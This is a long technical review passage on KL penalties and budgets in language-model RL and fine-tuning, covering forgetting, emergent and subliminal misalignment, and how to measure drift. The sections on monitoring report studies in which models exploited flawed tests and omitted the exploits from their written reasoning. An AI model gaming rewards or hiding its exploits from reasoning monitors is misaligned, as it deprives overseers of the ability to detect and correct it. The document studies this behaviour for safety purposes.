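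Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under certain conditions, that training with a reward of 0 or 1 leads to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy among those that are always correct. They treat training as a repeated cycle of discarding wrong responses and refitting the policy to the rest. They also assume that the model can represent a mixture of any two policies it can represent, which is not generally true of neural networks.

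Ordinary gradient steps can miss the correct policy closest to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two correct responses probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one 0.6. The closest policy that is always correct gives the correct responses 0.75 and 0.25. But if each response has its own logit, the policy gradient for a logit is proportional to that response's probability, so the more common correct response gains faster. When the policy reaches 99% accuracy, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.04, and the reverse KL is 1.02 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.86 for that accuracy. Training on the model's own samples favours policies close to the reference model, but it can still suppress correct responses that were already rare.

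These experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, but did not compare reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty. If forgetting does follow KL, a penalty should reduce it further. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger KL on a new task damages old abilities, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models. They also did not study reinforcement learning on samples from older policies, which is now common in large training runs.

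### Anchoring only the correct responses

An ordinary KL penalty preserves the reference's mistakes along with its abilities. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two. Let $Z$ be a policy's probability of giving a correct response, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be its distributions over correct and incorrect responses. The forward KL then has three parts:

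$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(Z_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, Z) + Z_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi^+) + (1 - Z_{\mathrm{ref}})\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^- \,\|\, \pi^-)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(Z_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, Z)$ compares only the chances of being right or wrong. This part holds accuracy near the reference's level, and the last part preserves its pattern of mistakes. The proposed method, correctness-conditioned KL regularisation (CoKL), penalises only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi^+)$. Its optimum is always correct and keeps the reference's proportions among correct responses. In the example with two correct responses, that gives 0.75 and 0.25.

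With an ordinary reverse-KL penalty and rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy's accuracy is

$$Z^* = \sigma\left(\log \frac{Z_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1 - Z_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimum solves it 7% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. With forward KL, the figure at β = 0.1 is 90%. At β = 0.001, it is at least 99.9% with either penalty. CoKL therefore avoids only a negligible loss of accuracy at the small values of β that many recipes use, at least if training reaches the optimum.

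CoKL uses the reference model only before training, to generate several responses to each prompt. The program stores the responses that pass the correctness check. Training then raises the probability of these stored responses and lowers the probability of correct responses that the current policy generates to the same prompts. On average, the penalty therefore affects only the relative probabilities of correct responses. This requires generating extra text but avoids keeping a second model in memory during training.

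The researchers tested CoKL on Qwen3 models that first learned mathematics and then trained on general chat with a learned reward model. The penalties were meant to keep the models from forgetting the mathematics. In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means the model forgot nothing, and 0 means it forgot as much as a model trained without a penalty. A chat score of 100 means it improved as much as a model trained without a penalty.

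| Penalty | 0.6B, maths | 0.6B, chat | 1.7B, maths | 1.7B, chat | 4B, maths | 4B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| Training on stored correct responses | 74 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 43 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

Every method in the table except reverse KL prevented much of the forgetting at all three model sizes. CoKL had the best average of mathematics and chat scores, but led the next best method by only 1.4 to 2.4 points. Training on stored correct responses alone gave most of the benefit. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 75 to 4 when the researchers removed that part of CoKL from its training.

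The reverse-KL result for the largest model is hard to interpret. A score of −340 means the model lost, on average, more than four times as much as it did without a penalty. The scale exaggerates small differences if the unpenalised model forgot little, but the penalty clearly failed to protect the model in that run. The chat scores come from a reward model, so they may partly reflect over-optimisation. CoKL needs a way to check answers, so it cannot directly protect abilities such as tact or good writing style.

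### When the reward comes from preferences

The penalty remains common when the reward comes from human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as typical of RLHF, where it guards against errors in the reward model. Lambert says the penalty now plays a smaller role because verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation.

Preference training also causes forgetting, which researchers call the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The larger ones reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave a much better trade-off between alignment and forgetting. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, OpenAI used a KL penalty and also continued training on ordinary text from the model's original training data, to restore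 scores that RLHF had lowered on standard language tests.

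## How does a KL penalty affect misaligned behaviour and written reasoning?

A KL penalty can keep bad behaviour learned in one area from spreading to others. However, it also blocks some harmless learning, and the protection may not last once the penalty is removed. In reinforcement learning, the penalty can also make bad behaviour harder to detect. Models trained with it still learned to exploit flawed tests, but their written reasoning mentioned the exploits less often.

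### A defence against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may then endorse extremist politics, as *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared a KL penalty with several other defences. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The KL penalty added 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the same examples, to the usual loss for imitating examples. The table shows how often a judge model rated the models' answers to general questions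 as coherent but misaligned.

| Training data | 7B, no penalty | 7B, KL penalty | 32B, no penalty | 32B, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 40.8% | 5.8% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 40.8% | 2.9% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the misalignment in every case but one, the larger model trained on legal advice, where it removed 86%. It also reduced what the smaller model learned from the examples themselves, cutting misaligned answers within the training domain by between 31% and 62%.

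The team then trained models on harmless tasks to test whether the penalty hindered learning. One task was algebra in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while the penalised model scored 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

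The stated objective does not fully explain the failure at algebra. If the original model is certain of the old answer, and the loss and penalty are averaged over the same tokens, the optimum with a forward-KL penalty weight of 0.1 still gives the new answer a probability of 91%. The model trained for only one pass over the data, so it may not have come close to the optimum, or the code may scale the two terms differently.

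A 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning improved from 66.3% to 90.7% on school mathematics without a KL penalty. With the penalty coefficient β set to 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it scored 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the strongest penalty left it worse than before training. These figures are averages over three seeds, but most of the other results come from single runs.

The suppression is also easy to undo. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that minimal training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. Soligo's team attribute emergent misalignment to general misalignment being more stable than narrow misalignment and requiring smaller parameter changes. If that is right, the penalty holds the model at a narrow solution that training without the penalty tends to leave.

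A KL penalty hinders learning partly because the divergence is measured on the training data, where the penalty directly opposes the new lesson. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) instead measured it on about 300 separate examples of good behaviour while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harmful medical advice. This worked better than more elaborate methods, and better than adding the same examples to the training data, but it still sacrificed some learning for alignment. In a second experiment, on sycophancy, the penalty protected alignment most on subjects close to those in the separate examples.

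Other defences may need no reference model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the target task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early can prevent misalignment. For GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate to 3% of the original removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance. Kaczér's team got their best overall results by mixing in 5% ordinary instruction data, chosen because a misaligned model assigns it a much lower probability than an aligned model does. This cut misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model by 94% on average without blocking the algebra task.

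### Subliminal learning and a penalty that fades

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through training data that has no visible connection to the trait. For example, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls may come to prefer them too.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, applied a forward-KL penalty that stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then fades to zero. They tested it on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on number sequences raised the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and the fading penalty reduced this rise to 0.2. With worked solutions to mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9,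 while the gain in mathematical accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. Llama 3's accuracy gain fell further, from 34.8 points to 27.5.

The penalty's effect depended on when it was applied. One experiment tested whether a 1.5-billion-parameter student would answer English questions in French after its teacher had solved mathematics problems in French.

| KL penalty | Answers in French | Mathematical accuracy |
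|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full strength, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The French figures are averages over all of training, which favours early penalties because a late penalty cannot affect the first two passes. Even so, the protection clearly outlasted the penalty. If the measurements were evenly spaced, the student penalised only in the first pass must have answered in French about 8% of the time during the other two. Soligo found the opposite for emergent misalignment, so a temporary penalty may work for some traits and not others. Early stopping, which helped against emergent misalignment, did not prevent subliminal learning here.

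Yanagisawa's team could not reliably produce subliminal misalignment, so their results cover only preferences and style. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) produced it in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on a misaligned teacher's number sequences gave malicious responses 29.5% of the time. Their method measures how far the model has moved in the direction of one trait and penalises that movement only outside a set range. This lowered the rate to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. An ordinary KL penalty strong enough to do as well lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Unlike a KL penalty, however, the targeted method requires knowing which trait to watch for.

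A KL penalty also depends on a well-behaved reference model. Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher passes its misalignment to a student even when the student writes its own training text and the teacher only supplies the probability of each token. This training pulls the student toward the teacher's probabilities much as a KL penalty pulls a policy toward its reference, so a penalty toward a misaligned reference would presumably pass on that misalignment too.

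### Exploits missing from the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed that a KL penalty might make this monitoring less effective. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describes an attempt to reproduce a 2025 result from Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that models which learned to exploit flawed coding tests also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations.

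Golechha's team trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion. The prompt described ways to pass the tests without solving the problem and told the model not to use them. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, even through an exploit, and laying out the reasoning in the right format earned 1. Most of the models learned to exploit the tests anyway, with β at 0, 0.005 or 0.02. In Olmo models of both sizes, the run with β = 0.02 had more cases where the reasoning worked on an honest solution but the submitted code used an exploit. The team did not yet claim that the penalty caused this, because they had compared only two pairs of runs.

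*Preliminary investigation* (UK AISI, June 2026) tested this further, using problems that the model could solve less than 2% of the time, so exploits were almost the only way to earn the main reward. A judge model marked the reasoning as unfaithful if it did not match the output, for example if the output used an exploit that the reasoning never mentioned. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, reasoning was less faithful with β = 0.02 than with β = 0 across three random seeds. In Qwen-2.5-32B, the rate of unfaithful reasoning was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it, although this comparison used only one seed.

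The models that reasoned openly about their exploits were about three times as likely to behave badly on unrelated evaluations as the others, which were trained with a KL penalty. The misalignment went with the open reasoning, whether or not there was a penalty. When the team trained a model with both the penalty and a small deduction for unfaithful reasoning, its misalignment rate was also high. One explanation the team offers is that a model that reasons about cheating learns it as a general habit, while one that cheats without saying so only memorises a trick. This gives developers an awkward trade-off, since the models that are easiest to monitor may also generalise worst.

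### An unstated reward for familiar reasoning

UK AISI explain the effect by treating the per-token penalty as an extra reward on every token, including those in the reasoning. The penalty is small for reasoning that resembles the reference model's, which is mostly about solving the problem. Suppose the trained model always includes a remark about exploiting the tests, and the reference model would include it once in 10,000 responses. At β = 0.02, the penalty for the remark is 0.02 × ln 10,000, or 0.18 units of reward, which is far too little to discourage an exploit that earns 4. But if the model can carry out the exploit without discussing it, it still earns the 4, and leaving out the remark raises its total reward by 0.18.

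If the model has to reason about the exploit to find it, the reward for passing the tests reinforces the open reasoning and easily outweighs the penalty. The effect therefore depends on exploits being simple enough to use without written reasoning. When the team gave three commercial models coding and other tasks with known exploits, the models could nearly always find one without reasoning first.

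Applying the penalty only to the final code, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that pressure on the reasoning tokens contributes to unfaithful reasoning, but it also shows that this pressure is not the only cause. The same network writes both parts, so a penalty on the code can still affect the reasoning. Deducting 0.5 for unfaithful reasoning, against a reward of 4, made the reasoning almost completely faithful, but the team warns that a model might learn to satisfy the judge without being open.

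Two theoretical papers describe a related imbalance. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) points out that reasoning may contribute 100 to 500 terms to the token-level penalty, while a decision such as whether to stop contributes only one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that, when the reward depends only on the final answer, a per-token penalty discourages changes to the answer less than changes to the reasoning before it. Both arguments depend on the penalty being spread over many tokens. In practice, once the model has written one unusual sentence, the reference model may assign fairly high probability to the next ones, so the rest of the passage adds little to the penalty.

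### Readable reasoning can still leave things out

The penalty makes monitoring easier by helping to keep the reasoning in language that people can read. R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning without first learning from example solutions, switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves, in its theoretical setting, that limiting such drift always lowers the expected reward. It also notes that a penalty on language mixing made DeepSeek's model easier to read but reduced its performance. Leaving out the KL penalty to get more candid reasoning could therefore produce reasoning that people can't follow.

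Models trained without a KL penalty can also exploit a reward without saying so in their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions, using an objective with no KL term. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured exceeding it. The models wrote up to three times the permitted length while reasoning mostly about how to stay within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward. When the researchers repeated the training with a description of the actual reward in half of the prompts, the monitor flagged 85%. A KL penalty is therefore one of several causes of exploits that the reasoning does not mention, which also fits the 70% rate in Qwen without a penalty.

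UK AISI also caution that all of their training problems shared the same three simple exploits, which makes memorisation easier than in varied training. Leading developers may filter out such flaws, and their models may reason more faithfully to begin with. It is not publicly known which of these developers use a KL penalty. UK AISI still conclude that a developer who says it does not train on a model's reasoning should disclose any such penalty, because using one does train on that reasoning.

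### Penalties on selected tokens

Several methods already vary the penalty from token to token, mainly to improve accuracy or shorten responses. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) gives tokens different KL and clipping limits according to their entropy. It keeps low-entropy tokens, which mostly carry facts or complete words, closer to their original probabilities, and allows more change at high-entropy tokens, where the reasoning tends to branch. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also applies its KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, with the strongest penalty on those that contribute most to entropy collapse. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the usual β for essential tokens but sets it to zero for redundant ones once a response exceeds its length limit.

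The two entropy-based methods loosen the KL penalty where a model might start discussing an exploit, so they could in principle reduce the pressure not to mention it. Their designers had other aims, and UK AISI's experiment with the final code suggests that exempting part of the text from the penalty would solve only part of the problem.

### Would a total KL budget work differently?

UK AISI did not test a KL budget, so its effect has to be inferred from the mathematics. Replacing a fixed β with a budget would make little difference by itself, because the two have the same optimum when β equals the budget's Lagrange multiplier. However, a budget so loose that the multiplier falls to zero would remove the KL pressure on the written reasoning.

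Measuring divergence over the whole response could matter more. UK AISI put their per-token penalty in the loss, where it ignores how each token affects those that follow. It therefore pulls the reasoning toward the reference model's usual reasoning without counting how unlikely an exploit would then be under the reference. A total KL counts both how far the reasoning diverges and how unlikely the exploit is after it.

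Suppose the reference model mentions the exploit in 0.1% of its responses and uses it in half of those, but uses it after ordinary reasoning in only one in 100,000 responses. A policy that always exploits the tests openly then has a KL divergence of 7.6 nats from the reference model, and one that always exploits them silently has a divergence of 11.5 nats. Under a limit on total KL, the optimal policy would mention the exploit in 98% of the responses that use it. The per-token loss would still favour ordinary reasoning.

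The result reverses if the reference can easily use the exploit without discussing it. If it does so in 1% of responses with ordinary reasoning, the silent policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 4.6 nats, and silent exploits are 20 times as common as open ones at the optimum. UK AISI's prompts described the exploits to the model, which makes this case plausible. A total budget might therefore encourage openness about exploits the model has to work out, but probably not about simple ones. A fixed penalty that counts later tokens, such as $k_1$ in the reward, should behave the same way.

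## What do the settings tell a person about how far the model can move?

Of the four common settings, only the KL budget D directly limits how far the model may end up from its reference policy. The clip range ε and the per-token threshold δ apply to single updates, and the coefficient β controls how strongly drift is penalised. The KL budget limits only an average, so even when training meets it, a rare behaviour can still become tens of thousands of times as common.

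### Comparing ε, β, δ and D

| | Clip range ε | Coefficient β | Threshold δ | Budget D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | None (a ratio of probabilities) | Reward per nat | Probability mass or nats, per token | Nats, per response or per token |
| Measured from | Sampling policy | Reference policy | Sampling policy | Reference policy |
| What the value bounds | Nothing | Only the optimum's KL, and loosely | Nothing if a mask applies it; the distribution in the objective with *TROLL* | The average KL, if training meets it |
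| What else predicts drift | Learning rate, number of updates, token probabilities | Reward scale, the reference's success rate, length of training | As for ε, plus the type of divergence and its estimator | Response length, mix of prompts |
| What to log | Share of tokens clipped at each limit, KL from both policies | KL from the reference, reward before the penalty | Share of tokens beyond δ, largest divergence | KL from the reference, the multiplier |

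The same ε can allow very different amounts of movement in different methods. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of tokens. Its limits on the geometric mean of a response's token ratios are 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. The paper's GRPO baseline used 0.2 and 0.27, which are more than 600 times as large. Yet at a geometric mean of 1.0004, a 1,000-token response has become 1.5 times as likely, and a 10,000-token response 55 times as likely.

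Within one method, a smaller ε doesn't reduce every kind of drift. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares upper clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28 in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. It measures drift with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2. With the limit at 0.2, more token positions stayed almost unchanged, but the positions that changed most moved further than they did at 0.28.

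Masking tokens doesn't make δ a bound either. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that masking a token removes a term from the loss but doesn't change how far apart the two policies are. The paper argues for excluding the entire response if any of its tokens violates the trust region.

β is good for ranking runs. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), which studies how to choose data for supervised fine-tuning, larger KL coefficients almost always went with lower KL on held-out text, with rank correlations between −0.90 and −0.95. Getting a distance from β is much harder. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.001, the bound given earlier on the optimum's KL comes to 1,000 nats, yet the optimum is never more than 4.6 nats away for a problem that the reference solves once in 100 attempts. Developers therefore tend to choose β by watching the KL that results. In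 *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the researchers tuned it until the KL preserved the helpfulness reward and kept entropy roughly constant.

A budget in nats is also hard to interpret without knowing the largest change possible. *SoFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that softens its training targets according to a single setting. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same value of that setting put the targets 0.739 nats per token from the original model on science and 0.363 on mathematics, but both distances were about 42% of the largest change possible in that subject. A relative limit may be easier to apply across subjects, though it doesn't give the absolute distance.

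### What a met budget guarantees

A KL budget does limit how common any behaviour can become. Sort all possible responses into those in which the behaviour happens and those in which it does not. By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes like this never increases the KL. If the behaviour has probability $p$ under the reference and $q$ under the trained policy, then

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; D$$

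Raising a behaviour's rate from one in a million to 1% makes the first term 0.092 and the second −0.010, so the change needs only about 0.08 nats. The table shows the highest rate each budget allows.

| Budget per response (nats) | Reference rate 1 in 1,000,000 | Reference rate 1 in 1,000 | Reference rate 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 22% | 36% |
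| 10 | 76% | No limit | No limit |

With a KL budget of 1 nat, a behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million conversations could appear in up to 95,000 per million. A policy can reach this limit by scaling up the probability of every response that contains the behaviour and scaling down all the others. Training will not usually do this, but a reward that favours the behaviour pushes the policy in that direction.

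The limit constrains how often something happens but not how bad it is. Kwa and colleagues note that, at a fixed KL, a policy can increase its proxy reward by exploiting errors less often but more severely.

A cap on total variation distance gives even less protection against rare harms than a cap on KL. A total variation cap of 0.01 allows any behaviour to reach a probability of 1%, including one that the reference would never show, whereas a finite KL cap rules out any behaviour to which the reference gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation cap, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. This is a problem if the reward is flawed, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

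A KL budget also limits changes in test scores. *TMS* (2026), a fine-tuning paper, proves that the average of any score between 0 and 1 changes by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This limit can be halved to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, because the change cannot exceed the total variation distance. Even with the tighter limit, guaranteeing that no average score moves by more than 5 percentage points requires a KL of at most 0.005 nats per response. From 2 nats upwards, the limit is at least 1, so it doesn't rule out any change in the score.

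These guarantees hold only for the true KL, and only for the prompts and sampling method the developer used to measure it.

### What an average hides

If the model's behaviour changes on only one prompt in 100, an average KL budget of 1 nat allows 100 nats on each of those prompts. Raising the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to 1 takes 13.8 nats on each of them, which adds only 0.14 nats to the average.

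Measuring KL separately for each type of prompt can expose this. For example, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, reports high KL throughout the response on safety prompts and very low KL on general ones, as intended. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measures KL separately on unusual inputs, ethics questions and prompts that might elicit toxic text. In its 1.5-billion-parameter models, training for reasoning caused much more drift than ordinary instruction tuning, and supervised fine-tuning caused the most.

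Drift is also uneven within a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the KL between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training was largely in the first few tokens. The Qwen Pilot Team found a similar but weaker concentration at the start of responses after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In 32-billion-parameter models, more than 83% of positions had almost no divergence after training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. After training with SimpleRL, a more conservative GRPO recipe, the figure was more than 98%.

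The Qwen Pilot Team tested whether the few changed positions mattered. They let one model write a response and replaced some of its tokens with the other model's choices, but only at positions where the two models diverged strongly. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME.

| Model writing the response | Source of replacements | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
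| Original | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 5.0% | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 7.8% | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 10.1% | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

For SimpleRL, about 30 to 40 tokens per response were enough to produce or remove the whole improvement. Averaging over every token would therefore dilute the changes that matter most. The experiment covers only mathematics, where one wrong step can spoil an answer.

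*Rebellious Student* (2026) counts how often a token that had a probability below 0.001 in the original model becomes the most likely choice. Among the positions that changed most, this happened over ten times as often with the paper's own training method as with the alternatives. In the Qwen study, by contrast, the new top token at strongly changed positions was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time. Two runs with the same average KL could differ greatly in how often such unlikely tokens become the top choice.

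For single updates, Qi and colleagues give one bound based on the largest divergence and another based on the average. The second is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L'_\mu(\pi) - 4\xi\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

where $L'_\mu(\pi)$ is the predicted gain, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the expected sum of the total variation distances over a response. Take responses of 1,000 tokens and rewards of 0 or 1. If one position moves by 0.01 and the rest stay put, the possible error is 200 under the bound based on the maximum and 0.04 under the one based on the average. If every position moves by 0.0001, the errors are 0.02 and 0.4, so neither bound is always tighter. A large shift after a passage that the model writes once in 10,000 responses hardly affects the average. That is fine for expected reward, which is all the bound protects, but not if the text that follows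 is dangerous.

### Changes of style can cost many nats

A high KL can also come from changes nobody would mind. Suppose that at 20 places in a response the reference is equally likely to use either of two phrasings, and the trained policy always uses the first. If the choices are independent, the policy's KL from the reference is 13.9 nats, slightly more than it takes to make certain a behaviour that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference.

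*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model had a KL of 0.03 from the original, similar to the effect of storing the model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. If the figure is an average per token, as seems likely, it adds up to 30 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Much of the drift from post-training looks stylistic. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that alignment mainly changed discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) found that a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned one also differed mostly on stylistic tokens, especially at the start of sentences.

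But developers can't simply subtract style from the total. Accuracy collapsed when the Qwen Pilot Team swapped in other tokens, even though most were plausible and a reader might often have considered them interchangeable with the originals. A word such as "Wait" is stylistic in one sense, but it can also start a check that catches an error.

### Reading the curves during a run

A rising multiplier means that the measured KL has kept exceeding the budget despite the current penalty. The reward may be affecting the policy more strongly than before, perhaps only because its scale has grown. If the KL does not fall as the multiplier rises, the penalty's gradient may be wrong, as it is when $k_1$ is used in the loss. The multiplier also accumulates estimation errors, so one noisy batch can affect it for many updates.

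A multiplier of zero suggests that the budget is loose, and the policy may still have moved far from its reference. Rajput and Vogelstein's experiment had a second constraint that limited conversations to an average of four turns. The highest average in any batch was 3.33, so this constraint's multiplier stayed at zero and the limit never influenced training.

The share of clipped tokens is easy to measure precisely. In a batch of a million tokens, the sampling error on a share of 1% is about 0.01 percentage points if the tokens are independent. The share is harder to interpret, because clipping acts mostly on rare tokens and can miss large changes to common ones. In one of Qi's runs, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15.

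Comparing the share of tokens or responses clipped by different methods can mislead. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, a gap that adjusting the clip ranges did not close, yet GSPO learned faster. In *Rethinking GSPO* (2025), GSPO clipped 9.5% of responses on average, and the share ranged from 0% to 17.2% during a stable run. *DCPO* (2025) reports that the trend in the clipped share under GRPO varies with model size, and that the share rises during DAPO training.

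Changes in the clipped share within one run are more informative, especially if the developer logs the upper and lower limits separately. Park and colleagues showed that clipping at the two limits pushes entropy in opposite directions. It also helps to look at which tokens are clipped. In *DLER* (2025), only about 1% of tokens were clipped at the upper limit, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. A clipped share that stays at zero may mean that the range has the wrong scale, as it would if someone used GRPO's 0.2 with GSPO.

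A KL curve shows how far the policy has moved, but not whether the move was useful. A flat curve doesn't prove that the policy has stopped changing, because the policy can change while staying the same distance from the reference. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how a model's responses can lose variety while the reward improves, the KL stabilises and each response scores well. Detecting this requires comparing many responses. Resetting the reference also restarts the curve at zero.

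Noise in the KL estimate can also hide rare behaviour. In the earlier example of a batch of 1,024 responses, the estimate's standard error was 0.16 nats, twice the KL needed to raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to 1%. At that rate, the behaviour would appear in about ten of the responses, and a person or judge model looking for it could find it far more easily there than in the KL curve.

### Behavioural tests or a divergence figure?

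For a known risk, direct tests are much more informative than a KL budget. If a behaviour occurred in 9.5% of responses, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be about 5%. Thirty responses without the behaviour therefore support an upper limit of 9.5% with 95% confidence. A 1-nat budget gives roughly the same limit with certainty if the reference model shows the behaviour once in a million responses. A thousand responses without the behaviour support a limit of 0.3%, which would require a budget of about 0.02 nats. The KL bound also requires knowing how often the reference model shows the behaviour, which is hard to measure when it is rare.

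Experiments also show that a lower KL does not always mean better behaviour. In one of *SAFE-DRIFT*'s comparisons, the method that best preserved the model's scores on other tasks did not have the lowest KL. In *Robust Policy Optimization*, among models whose KL stayed below a threshold, those with larger KL remained safer after later fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on small budgets, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a reward rises and test results fall, Verma recommends first checking the parts of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour.

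Measuring KL is useful because tests cover only what someone thought to test. The data-processing bound applies to every yes-or-no question about a response, including those nobody has asked. Similarly, Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from KL on the new task without knowing which old abilities were at risk. The bound is too weak to replace tests for rare harms, but measuring KL can help developers decide what to test. They can find the prompts and tokens where the policy has moved furthest and read those responses.

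Cohen and colleagues coloured each token by its KL in transcripts from the teacher that learned to say nothing. The colours showed the KL from falling silent and a smaller, one-time contribution where the policy with the 20-nat budget switched from double to single line spacing. Few people would have thought to test for this switch, which let the policy fit more turns into each conversation and so collect more reward.
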